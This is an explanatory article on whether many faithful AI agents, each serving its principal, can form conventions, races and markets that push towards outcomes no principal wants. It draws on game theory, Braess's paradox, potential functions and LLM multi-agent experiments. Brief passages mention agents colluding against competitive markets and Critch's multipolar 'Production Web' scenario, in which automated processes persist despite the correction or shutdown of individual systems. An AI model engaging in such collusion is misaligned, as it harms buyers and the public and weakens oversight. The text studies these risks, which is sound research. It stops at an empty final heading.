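# Conventions, markets and institutions formed by AI agents that each serve a human faithfully

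## What are faithful AI agents, conventions and institutions?

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It writes messages, buys and sells, negotiates, and hands work to other programs. As agents become common, those with different principals deal with each other more often, and their dealings produce prices, shared message formats and habits about who gives way to whom. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of agents already traded million-dollar assets and recommended actions to commanders in battle, while developers still tested their systems in isolation.

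Most AI safety research concerns whether a single system does what its user wants. Researchers who study populations of agents can assume that each agent does, and examine whether many of them, adjusting to each other, can produce an outcome nobody asked for. If so, they can also examine whether that outcome is anything more than ordinary disagreement among the people the agents work for.

### Faithful agents

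The usual starting point is a definition from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". "Operator" here means the principal. In a later interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment" for this property. An agent that has it is intent-aligned or, more briefly, faithful.

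The word "trying" matters because Christiano meant the definition to describe the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an agent buys apples because it thinks its principal likes them, but the principal prefers oranges, the agent has failed. It still counts as aligned, because it was trying to do what the principal wanted. A faithful agent can also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unfaithful AI while trying to build a faithful one. Teaching it more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. So when a population of faithful agents produces a bad result, simple error is always a possible explanation, and anyone making a general claim about such populations has to specify how skilled they assume the agents are.

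Faithfulness also differs from following instructions literally. If a principal asks for the cheapest flight and the agent books one with two overnight stops, the agent has followed the instruction but probably hasn't done what the principal wanted. Christiano's aligned assistant tries to find out what the principal wants, which includes judging when to ask. It considers how much the decision matters, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be.

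Faithfulness also does not imply that an agent is good for society. Christiano's definition covers only the agent and its principal, so other people count only as far as the principal cares about them. An agent may be perfectly faithful even if it buys up concert tickets the moment they go on sale so that its principal can resell them at three times the price.

Christiano himself called the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine to try. He argued that one can't simply infer a system's motive from the objective its training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans mostly don't pursue it. He thought "what H wants" was an even bigger problem. This vagueness matters more once there are many agents. If a company tells its agent to hurry only because its rivals' agents are hurrying, it wants the hurry in one sense but not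 in another.

### Two small games

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its simplest tool is a payoff table. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road with no markings. Each driver has to keep left or keep right, and all that matters is that both make the same choice.

| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
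| **Car A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Car A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pattern of behaviour in which no participant can gain by changing course alone. This table has two equilibria that involve no randomising, one where both drivers keep left and one where both keep right. If both keep left and A alone switches, A's payoff drops from 1 to 0. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one side over the other. This is a pure coordination game, in which the participants' interests coincide and the only difficulty is matching, so the drivers can still crash even though they want the same thing.

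The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. In the original story, two prisoners are interrogated separately. In a more everyday version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) credits to the economist Robert Sugden, two academics swap houses for a sabbatical. Each can look after the other's house or leave a mess, which is easier. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) used the payoffs below for the general game in *The Rules We Live By*.

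| | B looks after the house | B leaves a mess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A looks after the house** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A leaves a mess** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B looks after A's house, A gets 3 for looking after B's and 4 for leaving a mess. If B leaves a mess, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for leaving a mess too. Either way, A gets one point more by leaving a mess, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to leave a mess and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

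Handing the decision to a faithful agent doesn't change these numbers, but the agent's choice depends on whether they capture what the principal cares about. Bicchieri pointed out that if the payoffs are only sums of money, one can't tell from the table what a player will do. A benevolent person may prefer being cheated to cheating.

### Conventions, norms and institutions

The driving game has two equilibria, and real populations settle on one of them. In a 1969 book, the philosopher David Lewis took this as the model for convention in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his account of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because another solution would have worked, and self-perpetuating because nobody has a reason to deviate while the others conform. Conventions can form without anyone agreeing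 to them, as when prisoners of war came to use cigarettes as money with no authority to guide them.

Lewis's full definition also requires that the participants have roughly the same preferences and that the convention be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Later philosophers have disputed nearly every clause. Tyler Burge, for instance, imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that they still follow a convention. The looser definition is more convenient for software because it doesn't require deciding what a program knows. Under that definition, a convention is one of several possible equilibria that a population follows because others follow it.

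Bicchieri reserved the term "social norm" for situations like the house swap, where people's interests partly conflict but they can still gain jointly. By her definition, people who hold to a social norm prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. Some people also need to believe that breaking it might have bad consequences for them. When these conditions hold, the follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third, and being cheated last. If both players rank the outcomes this way, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the norm has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

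*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes the penalties and rewards that surround social norms as informal, such as gossip, blacklisting, praise and reputation. As a working definition, a norm is a shared pattern that lasts because of how members react to those who keep or break it. Most people who follow a norm may dislike it, while each takes everyone else's compliance as a sign of sincere belief, as Bicchieri's earlier chapter describes. Lewis expected conventions to become norms over time, because people tend to reproach or distrust anyone they see breaking one.

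"Institution" is the broadest of these terms. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), the economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". He included formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms and conventions, and the ways people enforce both. He compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. North's earlier article, *Institutions* (1991), uses game theory to explain how institutions help people cooperate. Cooperation is fairly easy when a few players meet repeatedly and know each other's record. It is hard to sustain among many strangers who meet only once, and effective institutions help by making cooperation more rewarding or defection less so.

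Two features of North's account need care when the players are programs. His constraints are "humanly devised", and a rule that agents work out among themselves fits that phrase awkwardly. It seems better to call any lasting set of rules and roles that structures interaction an institution, whether it is a market, a court or a constitution, and to leave open who devised it. The word "formal" is slippery too. Hodgson (2025), in *Formal and informal institutions*, proposed to follow and refine North's frequent habit of linking formal institutions to rules that a legal system enforces. On that usage a payment protocol between agents would count as informal if no court stood behind it, however exact its specification. (A protocol is an agreed format and sequence by which agents exchange messages, payments or tasks.)

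North also warned against assuming that institutions exist because they are good for everybody. He argued that those with the bargaining power to make formal rules generally make them to serve their own interests.

### Two claims about many faithful agents

One view of what to expect from a world full of faithful agents is the reduction claim: if every AI agent is faithful, any remaining danger from having many of them comes from conflict among their principals. Faithful agents have no aims of their own, so when two of them fight over a contract, it is because two companies want it. When a hundred of them are heading for a result that would hurt all hundred principals, each has a reason to warn its principal and to look for a deal that avoids it. The remaining problem is bargaining among people, who have long had tools for it, such as contracts, regulation and treaties.

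The reduction claim is about where problems come from if agents are faithful. It doesn't imply that agents will be faithful, or that things will go well if they are. People with faithful agents can still ruin each other, and the claim is consistent with the point by Hammond and colleagues that aligning agents with different actors won't prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

The reduction has to account for more than open conflict. Hammond and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where the rest of us want them to compete, as in a market). A defender of the reduction would presumably attribute miscoordination to a lack of skill or information, and treat collusion as a conflict between the agents' owners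 and buyers.

The rival claim is that markets, protocols and norms among faithful agents can push towards ends that none of the principals has. Because "ends" suggests a mind, a more careful term is "goal-like force". This means a tendency of a whole system towards a particular outcome that is not a goal of any member, where the tendency persists when members are disturbed or replaced.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, illustrated this kind of persistence with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler soon catches up. The leader can change along the way without changing where the group ends up. These walkers do want to reach the restaurant, so the example shows the persistence but not the missing goal. Critch called such a process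 agent-agnostic because it reaches much the same end whichever agents carry out its steps. He worried about competitive pressure to produce, which he described as a control loop that favours faster production and weeds out slower production, no matter which company or machine takes the next step. He argued that aligning or shutting down one system at a time might not be enough to stop it.

Critch didn't think such processes are agents, and he advised against anthropomorphising them. He also said his view doesn't contradict an account in terms of individual agents, and compared the two to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body. Hammond and colleagues go somewhat further, writing that groups of agents could develop goals that "cannot be ascribed to any individual". So the rival claim has milder and stronger versions, and the mildest may differ from the reduction claim mainly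 on whether people should intervene on the agents or on the rules under which they interact.

### One dinner, two assistants

A small example shows why it isn't obvious which of these claims to accept. Ana and Ben want to have dinner together on Friday at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's. Each leaves the booking to a faithful AI assistant.

If neither Ana nor Ben minds which place is booked, this is the driving game again. Their assistants might still book different places. Under the reduction, this has to count as a mistake, because Ana and Ben don't disagree. That seems reasonable, since competent assistants would message each other.

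Now suppose that Ana prefers Luigi's and Ben prefers Fabio's, though both would rather eat together than apart. The one who gets their favourite scores 2, the other scores 1, and both score 0 if they go to different restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an equilibrium of this game in which each side picks at random, choosing its own favourite two times in three. This treats the two equally, but they miss each other five times in nine and average only 2/3 each, less than the 1 either would get by giving in. If both sides instead follow the same coin toss, they always meet and average 3/2 each.

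But a shared coin works only if both assistants accept it, which makes it a convention, and a different one might have caught on first. Suppose assistants everywhere have settled on the rule that whoever proposes first chooses. The rule prevents missed dinners, and no assistant can do better by ignoring a proposal once it has arrived. But it also gives each assistant a reason to propose a little earlier than the other. After a while, both assistants are choosing restaurants three weeks ahead, before Ana or Ben has thought about Friday, although neither Ana nor Ben wanted that.

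According to the reduction claim, the early booking is just the form that Ana and Ben's disagreement about food has taken, and they could end it by telling their assistants to toss a coin. According to the rival claim, the pattern hardly depends on Ana and Ben. Bookings would still creep earlier with any other couple whose tastes differ, or with assistants from another manufacturer, and a single assistant that held back would only lose its principal her favourite restaurant. Couples who agree about food would help test these claims. If their assistants keep booking three weeks ahead because that is how assistants book, disagreement is no longer sustaining the pattern.

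## When does a shared pattern count as having a goal?

Many habits persist out of inertia, so a booking habit isn't goal-like just because it outlasts the disagreement behind it. Researchers in AI safety, the philosophy of mind and the study of norms have proposed further criteria, mostly for other purposes, and these criteria identify different things.

### Patterns that survive a change of cast

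In Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant, the group's progress is robust to disturbance and doesn't depend on who does what. Either property can occur without the other. A rumour passing down a line of people could go through anybody, but it stops if one of them keeps quiet. A surgeon can recover from many mishaps during an operation, but the operation would fail if a passer-by took the surgeon's place.

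Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that when such a process is robust, a control loop is probably behind it. A control loop counteracts departures from some state, as a thermostat does with temperature. Among the walkers, the loop is presumably that people notice when they have fallen behind and speed up. In a market, it is competitive pressure. Critch told several versions of his main story, which is about a network of automated companies called the Production Web. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same.

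The loop also affects how the process can be stopped. Persuading a whole group not to go to a restaurant can be easier than persuading one member not to go. If markets are similar, changing the rules for every company may be easier than reforming companies one at a time. Critch therefore treated the problem as one of mechanism design, the design of rules that lead participants to a desired result. He didn't think all such processes were bad, and he endorsed a proposal for market-like competition among ways of regulating AI because he thought it could protect society.

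Critch preferred not to call these processes agents, but he sketched an informal definition for readers who wanted to. Under this definition, a process counts as an agent if its boundary cuts across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, and if it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. The walkers arguably meet this definition, which is a good reason not to call such processes agents.

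### Small targets and wide basins

Critch's account is vague about how similar the ends have to be and how many starting points have to lead to them. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) offers a more exact criterion. An optimizing system tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps heading for the same targets when something disturbs it on the way.

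One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is right. If someone changes the guess mid-run, say from 1.3 to 3, the next steps bring it back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A team building a house also recovers from interference. If a visitor removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning.

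Billiard balls fail the criterion because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap also fails, since it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back water that has escaped. A ball in a valley qualifies, but only weakly. It rolls back down after a push, but a barrier would stop it. If a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom is added, the system can overcome many more obstacles, so Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree.

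The definition doesn't require any part of the system to direct the rest. A tree grows towards its full size, and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down, but one can't divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized. This makes the definition convenient for markets, where it is hard to identify anything that directs the whole. It also makes the definition broad enough that an epidemic would probably qualify. Flint acknowledged that his concept is very close to what mathematicians call a dynamical system with attractors.

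Flint's notion of retargetability helps to separate these cases. One can give a robot a new goal by changing a few locations in its memory, but no comparably small change makes a ball roll to a different place. Retargeting a tree would require altering the DNA in all its cells. A competitive market seems closer to the tree. Its direction isn't stored in any single place, so redirecting it means changing the rules or a large share of the participants.

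### When it helps to speak of beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physical make-up, or from what someone designed it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this last way really does have beliefs.

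He saw that this could make everything count as having a goal. One could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but nobody learns anything from the prediction, because they already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desires to fit. A lot of talk about what "the market wants" looks similar, since commentators often supply the desire after seeing the price.

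Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. He argued that they would still miss something real if they didn't see that many other movements, even by other people, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. His argument resembles Critch's point about interchangeable agents. It also implies that a pattern can be real even if it can be predicted from its parts.

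A group agent must meet stricter conditions. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the philosopher Christian List, builds on his earlier work with Philip Pettit and sets out three requirements for any intentional agent: states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. List thinks that some firms and nation states qualify. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating the firm as a rational actor, and he argues that if an explanation needs that assumption, we have provisional grounds for believing it. A firm can be an agent even if people inside it disagree. Pedestrians on a street don't form an agent, and neither do workers on strike, even though the strikers act together and may share an intention.

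A market would normally fail these standards. Its prices respond to shortages, so perhaps it represents something, but it is hard to find anything in it that encodes a preferred state of affairs beyond what buyers and sellers want. Pettit (2023) includes authorising and constructing a voice among the elements of group agency, and a market usually has nobody authorised to speak for it. The company that runs a stock exchange might well pass, but it is a firm, not a market. Even a firm's agency is open to dispute, because a good enough account of how its members bargain might predict its decisions without treating it as an agent.

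### Races and conventions

Conventions are hard to judge by any of these criteria because they resist change even though their content is arbitrary. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) helps by proposing three tests for classifying norms, which a researcher can run on any population without knowing how its members think.

The regularity test is whether members become more alike in the trait under study. If they do, the researcher tests for social maintenance by removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other and checking whether the regularity disappears. Social maintenance requires that agents can influence one another and that they have a stake, meaning something they act as if they care about. Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape fail this second test, because the landscape produces the pattern. A language model also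 fails it when it gives up a correct answer after reading that several other participants chose a wrong one, as in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge discuss. Those participants were lines of text, so they couldn't react to anything the model did. A regularity that outlasts its enforcement can still pass if members of the same community once enforced it.

The multiple-equilibria test is to run the system many times under similar conditions and see whether it settles on different outcomes. Sharecropping contracts seem to pass this test. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages in which almost everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. If every run ends the same way, the pattern is social scaffolding. Anagnou and Salge's main example of this is the race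 among high-frequency traders, in which firms keep buying faster connections and no market settles on a slower speed. The pressure comes from the other firms, but the rules of the market allow only one outcome.

Anagnou and Salge were classifying norms rather than goals, but their distinction suggests that a race with one possible end seems more goal-like than a convention that could have turned out differently. One can change the firms or their starting speeds and still predict where the race will go, which is roughly what Flint's definition requires. Before a convention forms, however, the population isn't heading towards any particular one.

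Once a convention exists, however, it can look just as purposeful. Suppose a thousand drivers share a road, and each occasionally switches to whichever side most of the others use. If 600 start on the left, eventually all of them will keep left. If 100 are then moved to the right, they will drift back, as if the population had the goal of keeping left. But if 600 are moved, the whole population will end up on the right. So recovery from a small disturbance shows that a convention is established, but not that anything aimed for that particular convention.

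The boundary can also shift. Anagnou and Salge report that when language-model agents play a game in which they try to choose the same word, a large enough population may settle on the same word every time, which makes the result social scaffolding by their definition. An arbitrary convention can also set off a race whose direction is not arbitrary, as when the rule that whoever proposes first chooses led Ana and Ben's assistants to book earlier and earlier.

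### Measuring coordination in a group

A more quantitative approach is to measure whether a group carries information that its members lack individually. Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches are in different positions. If the positions are random, you learn nothing about the light from seeing one switch, but seeing both is enough to know whether it is on. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) calls this kind of information synergistic. Information is redundant if several sources each carry it, like two thermometers in one room, and unique if only one source does. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome in question.

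In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl (2025) tested groups of ten agents running GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Sensible agents tend to do the same thing, which can keep them from reaching a shared target. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 243, and each agent searches by halving the remaining range. They all guess 25, for a total of 250, then 12, 18, 21, 23 and finally 24, which brings the total to 240. Now they're stuck, because no whole number lies between 24 and 25. To reach 243, seven agents have to guess 24 and three have to guess 25, but they can't agree on who does which.

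Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents got only the instructions for the game. In the persona condition, each agent also got a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement those.

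One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

$$I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here V is the group's error, X is one agent's guess (measured as a deviation from an equal share of the target), and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score indicates synergy. Only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at the 5% significance level, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups, which gave a score above zero in all three conditions. In a separate test on pairs of agents, about 32% of groups showed significant synergy.

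The conditions differed more in whether the agents worked in a common direction. The guesses of three agents taken together gave almost no information about the group's next error in the plain and persona groups, but they were clearly informative in the theory-of-mind groups. In one stricter check, which subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that follow the feedback without coordinating, only the theory-of-mind groups still showed synergy between pairs. But success rates didn't differ significantly across the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both did better.

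The experiment gives some evidence that a prompt can change how a group coordinates, at least in this one game, but much weaker evidence of a group goal. Every agent's prompt told it to help the group reach the number, so the members had that goal from the start. The plain groups had synergy without any shared direction. Riedl also warned against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since it arises in systems as simple as models of contagion.

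Synergy and goals also differ in robustness. Riedl and Rosas describe synergy as fragile, because losing a single element can destroy it, and redundancy as robust. A goal-like force has to survive the loss of members, so we might expect it to be highly redundant. Suppose ten firms in a race behave identically, and each firm's current speed gives the same one bit of information about the industry's next speed. The formula above then gives 1 − 10 = −9, even though the race may be heading firmly towards one end. The result also depends on which parts, outcome and timescale the researcher chooses.

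### A checklist

For populations of faithful agents, these ideas suggest four things to check:

1. Does the population reach the same end from different starts? Experimenters can rerun a simulated population from scratch, varying the first moves and the order of meetings.
2. Does it recover after a disturbance? This means pushing some agents off the pattern and finding out how large a push it can absorb.
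3. Does the pattern survive when members are replaced? The replacements should include agents built on other models and agents whose principals want different things, since copies of one model may simply share a bias.
4. Does the pattern allow better predictions than the members' own goals do? The people walking to the restaurant fail here, because they all want to get there.

The prediction check is the most open to dispute. Someone who knows the rules of the market and knows that every trading firm wants profit can predict a race for speed. A defender of the reduction claim could say that the firms' goals therefore explain everything. But the same race would follow from many different sets of goals, as long as each firm gained by being faster than its rivals, so the prediction may depend more on the rules than on the goals.

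## How can faithful agents reach a result that none of their principals wants?

A race for speed among trading firms is hard to analyse exactly, because outsiders don't know everything the firms want. Road traffic is easier, because one can write down what every driver wants and how long each road takes to drive, and then work out where the cars will go.

### A shortcut that makes every trip longer

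Suppose 4,000 people drive from Start to End each morning. Each wants only a short trip and has a faithful route-planning agent. One route goes through junction A and the other through junction B. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on that road, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes T/100 minutes. The route with more cars is slower, so agents move their drivers to the other until each route has 2,000 cars. Every trip then takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

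Now the city opens a road from A to B, so short that it takes no time to drive. The first agent to use it sends its driver from Start to A, across to B and on to End, which takes 20 + 0 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes. This saves almost 25 minutes, so other agents do the same. By the time 2,500 cars use the shortcut, with the rest split evenly between the old routes, the new route takes 65 minutes, as long as every trip took before the road opened. But the old routes now take 77.5 minutes, so the remaining agents switch too. Once all 4,000 cars use the shortcut, every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a worked example from a mathematics lab in Heidelberg, points out that a lone driver who returns to an old route needs 85 minutes.

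The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968. It can occur without any agent making a mistake. Whatever the other agents do, getting from A to End takes 45 minutes directly and at most 40 through B, and getting from Start to B takes 45 minutes directly and at most 40 through A. Better forecasts therefore wouldn't change any agent's route. The drivers are in a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players, and Nagurney (2020) stresses that the paradox occurs only where road users act independently and don't cooperate.

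If the drivers had to choose between 80-minute trips and closing the shortcut, they would all vote to close it. The average trip would be slightly shorter if they instead kept it open for just 500 cars. Those 500 drivers would need 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, for an average of 64.7. But then the drivers would have to decide who gets to use the shortcut, or take turns. So the principals can agree that a result is bad and still have opposed interests in what replaces it.

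*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) describes the paradox as neither rare nor anomalous, and lists New York, Boston and Seoul as places where researchers have observed it. In Seoul, traffic around the city sped up after the government removed an expressway. The evidence for Boston comes from a model, which researchers used to identify roads whose closure should shorten trips.

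### The quantity that traffic minimises

In 1973 the American economist Robert Rosenthal found a quantity that falls every time a driver switches to a faster route. It is now called a potential function:

$$\Phi = \sum_e \sum_{k=1}^{n_e} c_e(k)$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of cars on road $e$, and $c_e(k)$ is the time the road takes with $k$ cars on it. The formula adds up the cars' travel times as if they entered each road one at a time and each took only as long as the road takes with the cars so far. A road from Start to A with 2,000 cars then contributes 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 20 = 20,010 minutes. Its drivers actually spend a total of 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 minutes there.

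Before the shortcut opens, the two congestible roads contribute 20,010 each and the two 45-minute roads contribute 2,000 × 45 = 90,000 each, for a total of 220,020. Afterwards, each congestible road carries 4,000 cars and contributes 80,020, and the other roads contribute nothing, so the total falls to 160,040.

| | Without the shortcut | With the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per trip | 65 | 80 |
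| Total travel time (driver-minutes) | 260,000 | 320,000 |
| Rosenthal's potential | 220,020 | 160,040 |

The potential falls while total travel time rises because a switch changes the potential by exactly as much as it changes the switching driver's own travel time. When the first agent tries the shortcut, its driver leaves the 45-minute road from A to End and becomes the 2,001st car on the road from B to End. The potential therefore falls by 45 − 20.01 = 24.99, the number of minutes the driver saves. Each of the 2,000 drivers already on the road from B to End takes 0.01 minutes longer, but the potential doesn't include those delays.

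There are only finitely many ways to assign 4,000 cars to routes, so if agents switch one at a time, the potential can't fall forever. It stops falling when no agent can gain by switching, which is an equilibrium. The old 65-minute arrangement is still possible after the shortcut opens, and its potential is still 220,020, but agents switch routes until the potential falls to 160,040.

So the population minimises a quantity that no driver cares about and no agent needs to calculate. This is the most exact sense in which interaction can have its own objective. The traffic also fits Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system, since it reaches the same arrangement from any starting point and returns to it if someone diverts a thousand cars for a day. New drivers and other brands of agent make no difference as long as they prefer shorter trips.

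But the potential is calculated from the drivers' goals and the roads' travel times, so it doesn't compete with an explanation based on those goals. If the shortcut closes, the same drivers with the same goals return to 65 minutes. Calling the potential the traffic's "objective" is mathematically accurate, but it describes the drivers and roads together and doesn't imply that anything besides the drivers has a goal.

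### Where the potential function fails

Most games have no such function. In a 1996 paper, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the name "potential games" to those that have one, and showed that every finite potential game is equivalent to some congestion game like the one above.

Some interactions have no potential. Suppose two shops each hold a sale on either Saturday or Sunday. The small shop wants to choose the same day as the large one, to catch its crowds, while the large shop wants a day to itself. If both are on Saturday, the large shop's agent moves to Sunday. The small shop's agent follows, the large shop's agent moves back to Saturday, and the small shop's agent follows again. Each move benefits the shop that makes it, so a potential would have to fall four times and still end at its starting value, which is impossible. The two faithful agents can repeat this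 cycle indefinitely, and their interaction doesn't minimise any quantity.

Even in a potential game, the result depends on how agents adjust. In the traffic argument, they switched one at a time. Suppose instead that one morning, before the shortcut exists, 2,100 cars go through A and 1,900 through B, so the trips take 66 and 64 minutes. If all 4,000 agents look at these figures overnight and choose B, everyone's next trip takes 85 minutes. The following day they all choose A, and the trip takes 85 minutes again.

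Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) saw something similar with real language models in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*. They had 18 agents running GPT-4o choose routes for 40 rounds in a small version of Braess's network. Without the shortcut, the agents should have split nine and nine. When each agent received the full transcript of earlier rounds, only about 15% of the agents took the emptier route on average. When they received a compact summary instead, about 40% did.

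In this network, adding the shortcut raises the equilibrium cost of a trip from 300 to 360. How many agents took the shortcut depended heavily on what they read about the past. When agents saw full transcripts with everyone's choices and their own payoffs, an average of only 4.7 of 18 used it. When they saw a summary of only their own choices and how much better they could have done, the average was 17.7. In an earlier experiment with people, it was 14.8. The summaries helped agents find the route that was best for each of them, which generally left them with lower payoffs in the network with the shortcut.

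Simpler learning programs can do better than the equilibrium for a while. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated agents that keep a running estimate of how long each route takes, usually pick the one with the lowest estimate, and occasionally try a random one. Agents that learned quickly from their own trips and slowly from information about other routes tended to move in cycles, jumping from the congested equilibrium towards the even split and then drifting back. Their average trip was therefore shorter than at equilibrium. However, a designer could shorten its own user's trips by making its agent learn more slowly from the agent's own trips and faster about other routes. Once every designer chose settings in its own interest, much as drivers choose routes, little or none of the improvement was left.

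### When self-interest is enough

In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys what they like best among the things they can afford at current prices, and supply equals demand. The first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each proved in modern form in 1951, states that any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If the theorem applies to a market of faithful agents, they can't end up with a result that all their principals would exchange for another feasible one.

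The proof is short for an economy where people only trade goods they already own. Suppose dividing the goods differently would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ana's new bundle must cost more than her present one, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their present one, or they could have bought it and had money left for something extra. So the new bundles together cost more than the present ones at the same prices, which is impossible because they consist of the same goods.

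The theorem requires people to take prices as given, so nobody can be big enough to move them. It also requires that people always want a little more of something and that everything they care about has a price. Faithful agents could bring some markets closer to these conditions, for example by comparing thousands of offers that no person would have time to read. They could also take markets further away, if one company's system bought for so many people that its decisions moved prices. An efficient result can still be unfair, because a market in which one person owns nearly everything can meet all these conditions.

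Traffic violates the last condition, because road space in the example has no price. A driver who takes the shortcut delays others without paying for it. Economists call such an uncompensated effect on other people an externality. When everyone uses the shortcut, a driver who went back to the direct road from A to End would lose 5 minutes but save the 3,999 others 0.01 minutes each, or about 40 minutes in total. The others would gladly pay the driver to switch, but they have no market in which to do so. The proof therefore fails at the step that assumes people pay for everything their choices use up.

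### Can an economy be treated as one consumer?

Even if every market is efficient, the whole economy need not behave like one large shopper with tastes of its own. A sensible consumer who buys apples when they could have had pears for the same money shouldn't later buy pears when they could have had the same apples for less. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that the combined purchases of many such consumers can lack almost all of this consistency, a result known as the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem.

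Only a few properties of individual demand are sure to carry over to total demand. Small price changes have small effects, doubling every price changes nothing, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. Except when some price is close to zero, any pattern of total demand with these properties could come from an economy of rational consumers. Such an economy may have several equilibria, and prices that rise when goods are short and fall when they are plentiful may never settle at any of them.

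This happens because price changes also change how rich people are. Suppose some people grow apples, others bake bread, and the growers are especially fond of apples. When the price of apples rises, the growers get richer and the bakers poorer. The growers may then eat so many more apples that total demand for apples rises too. A single consumer who owned all the apples and all the bread would not get richer from the higher price, and would want fewer apples.

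The theorem concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that real economies behave this wildly. Under restrictive assumptions, for instance if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way regardless of income, one can treat an economy as a single consumer. Still, the theorem is a problem for anyone who infers that a market has coherent goals because all its members do. Only certain games have a potential function like Rosenthal's, and a population of faithful agents may have no counterpart to it and still produce bad results.

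### Language models sharing a limited resource

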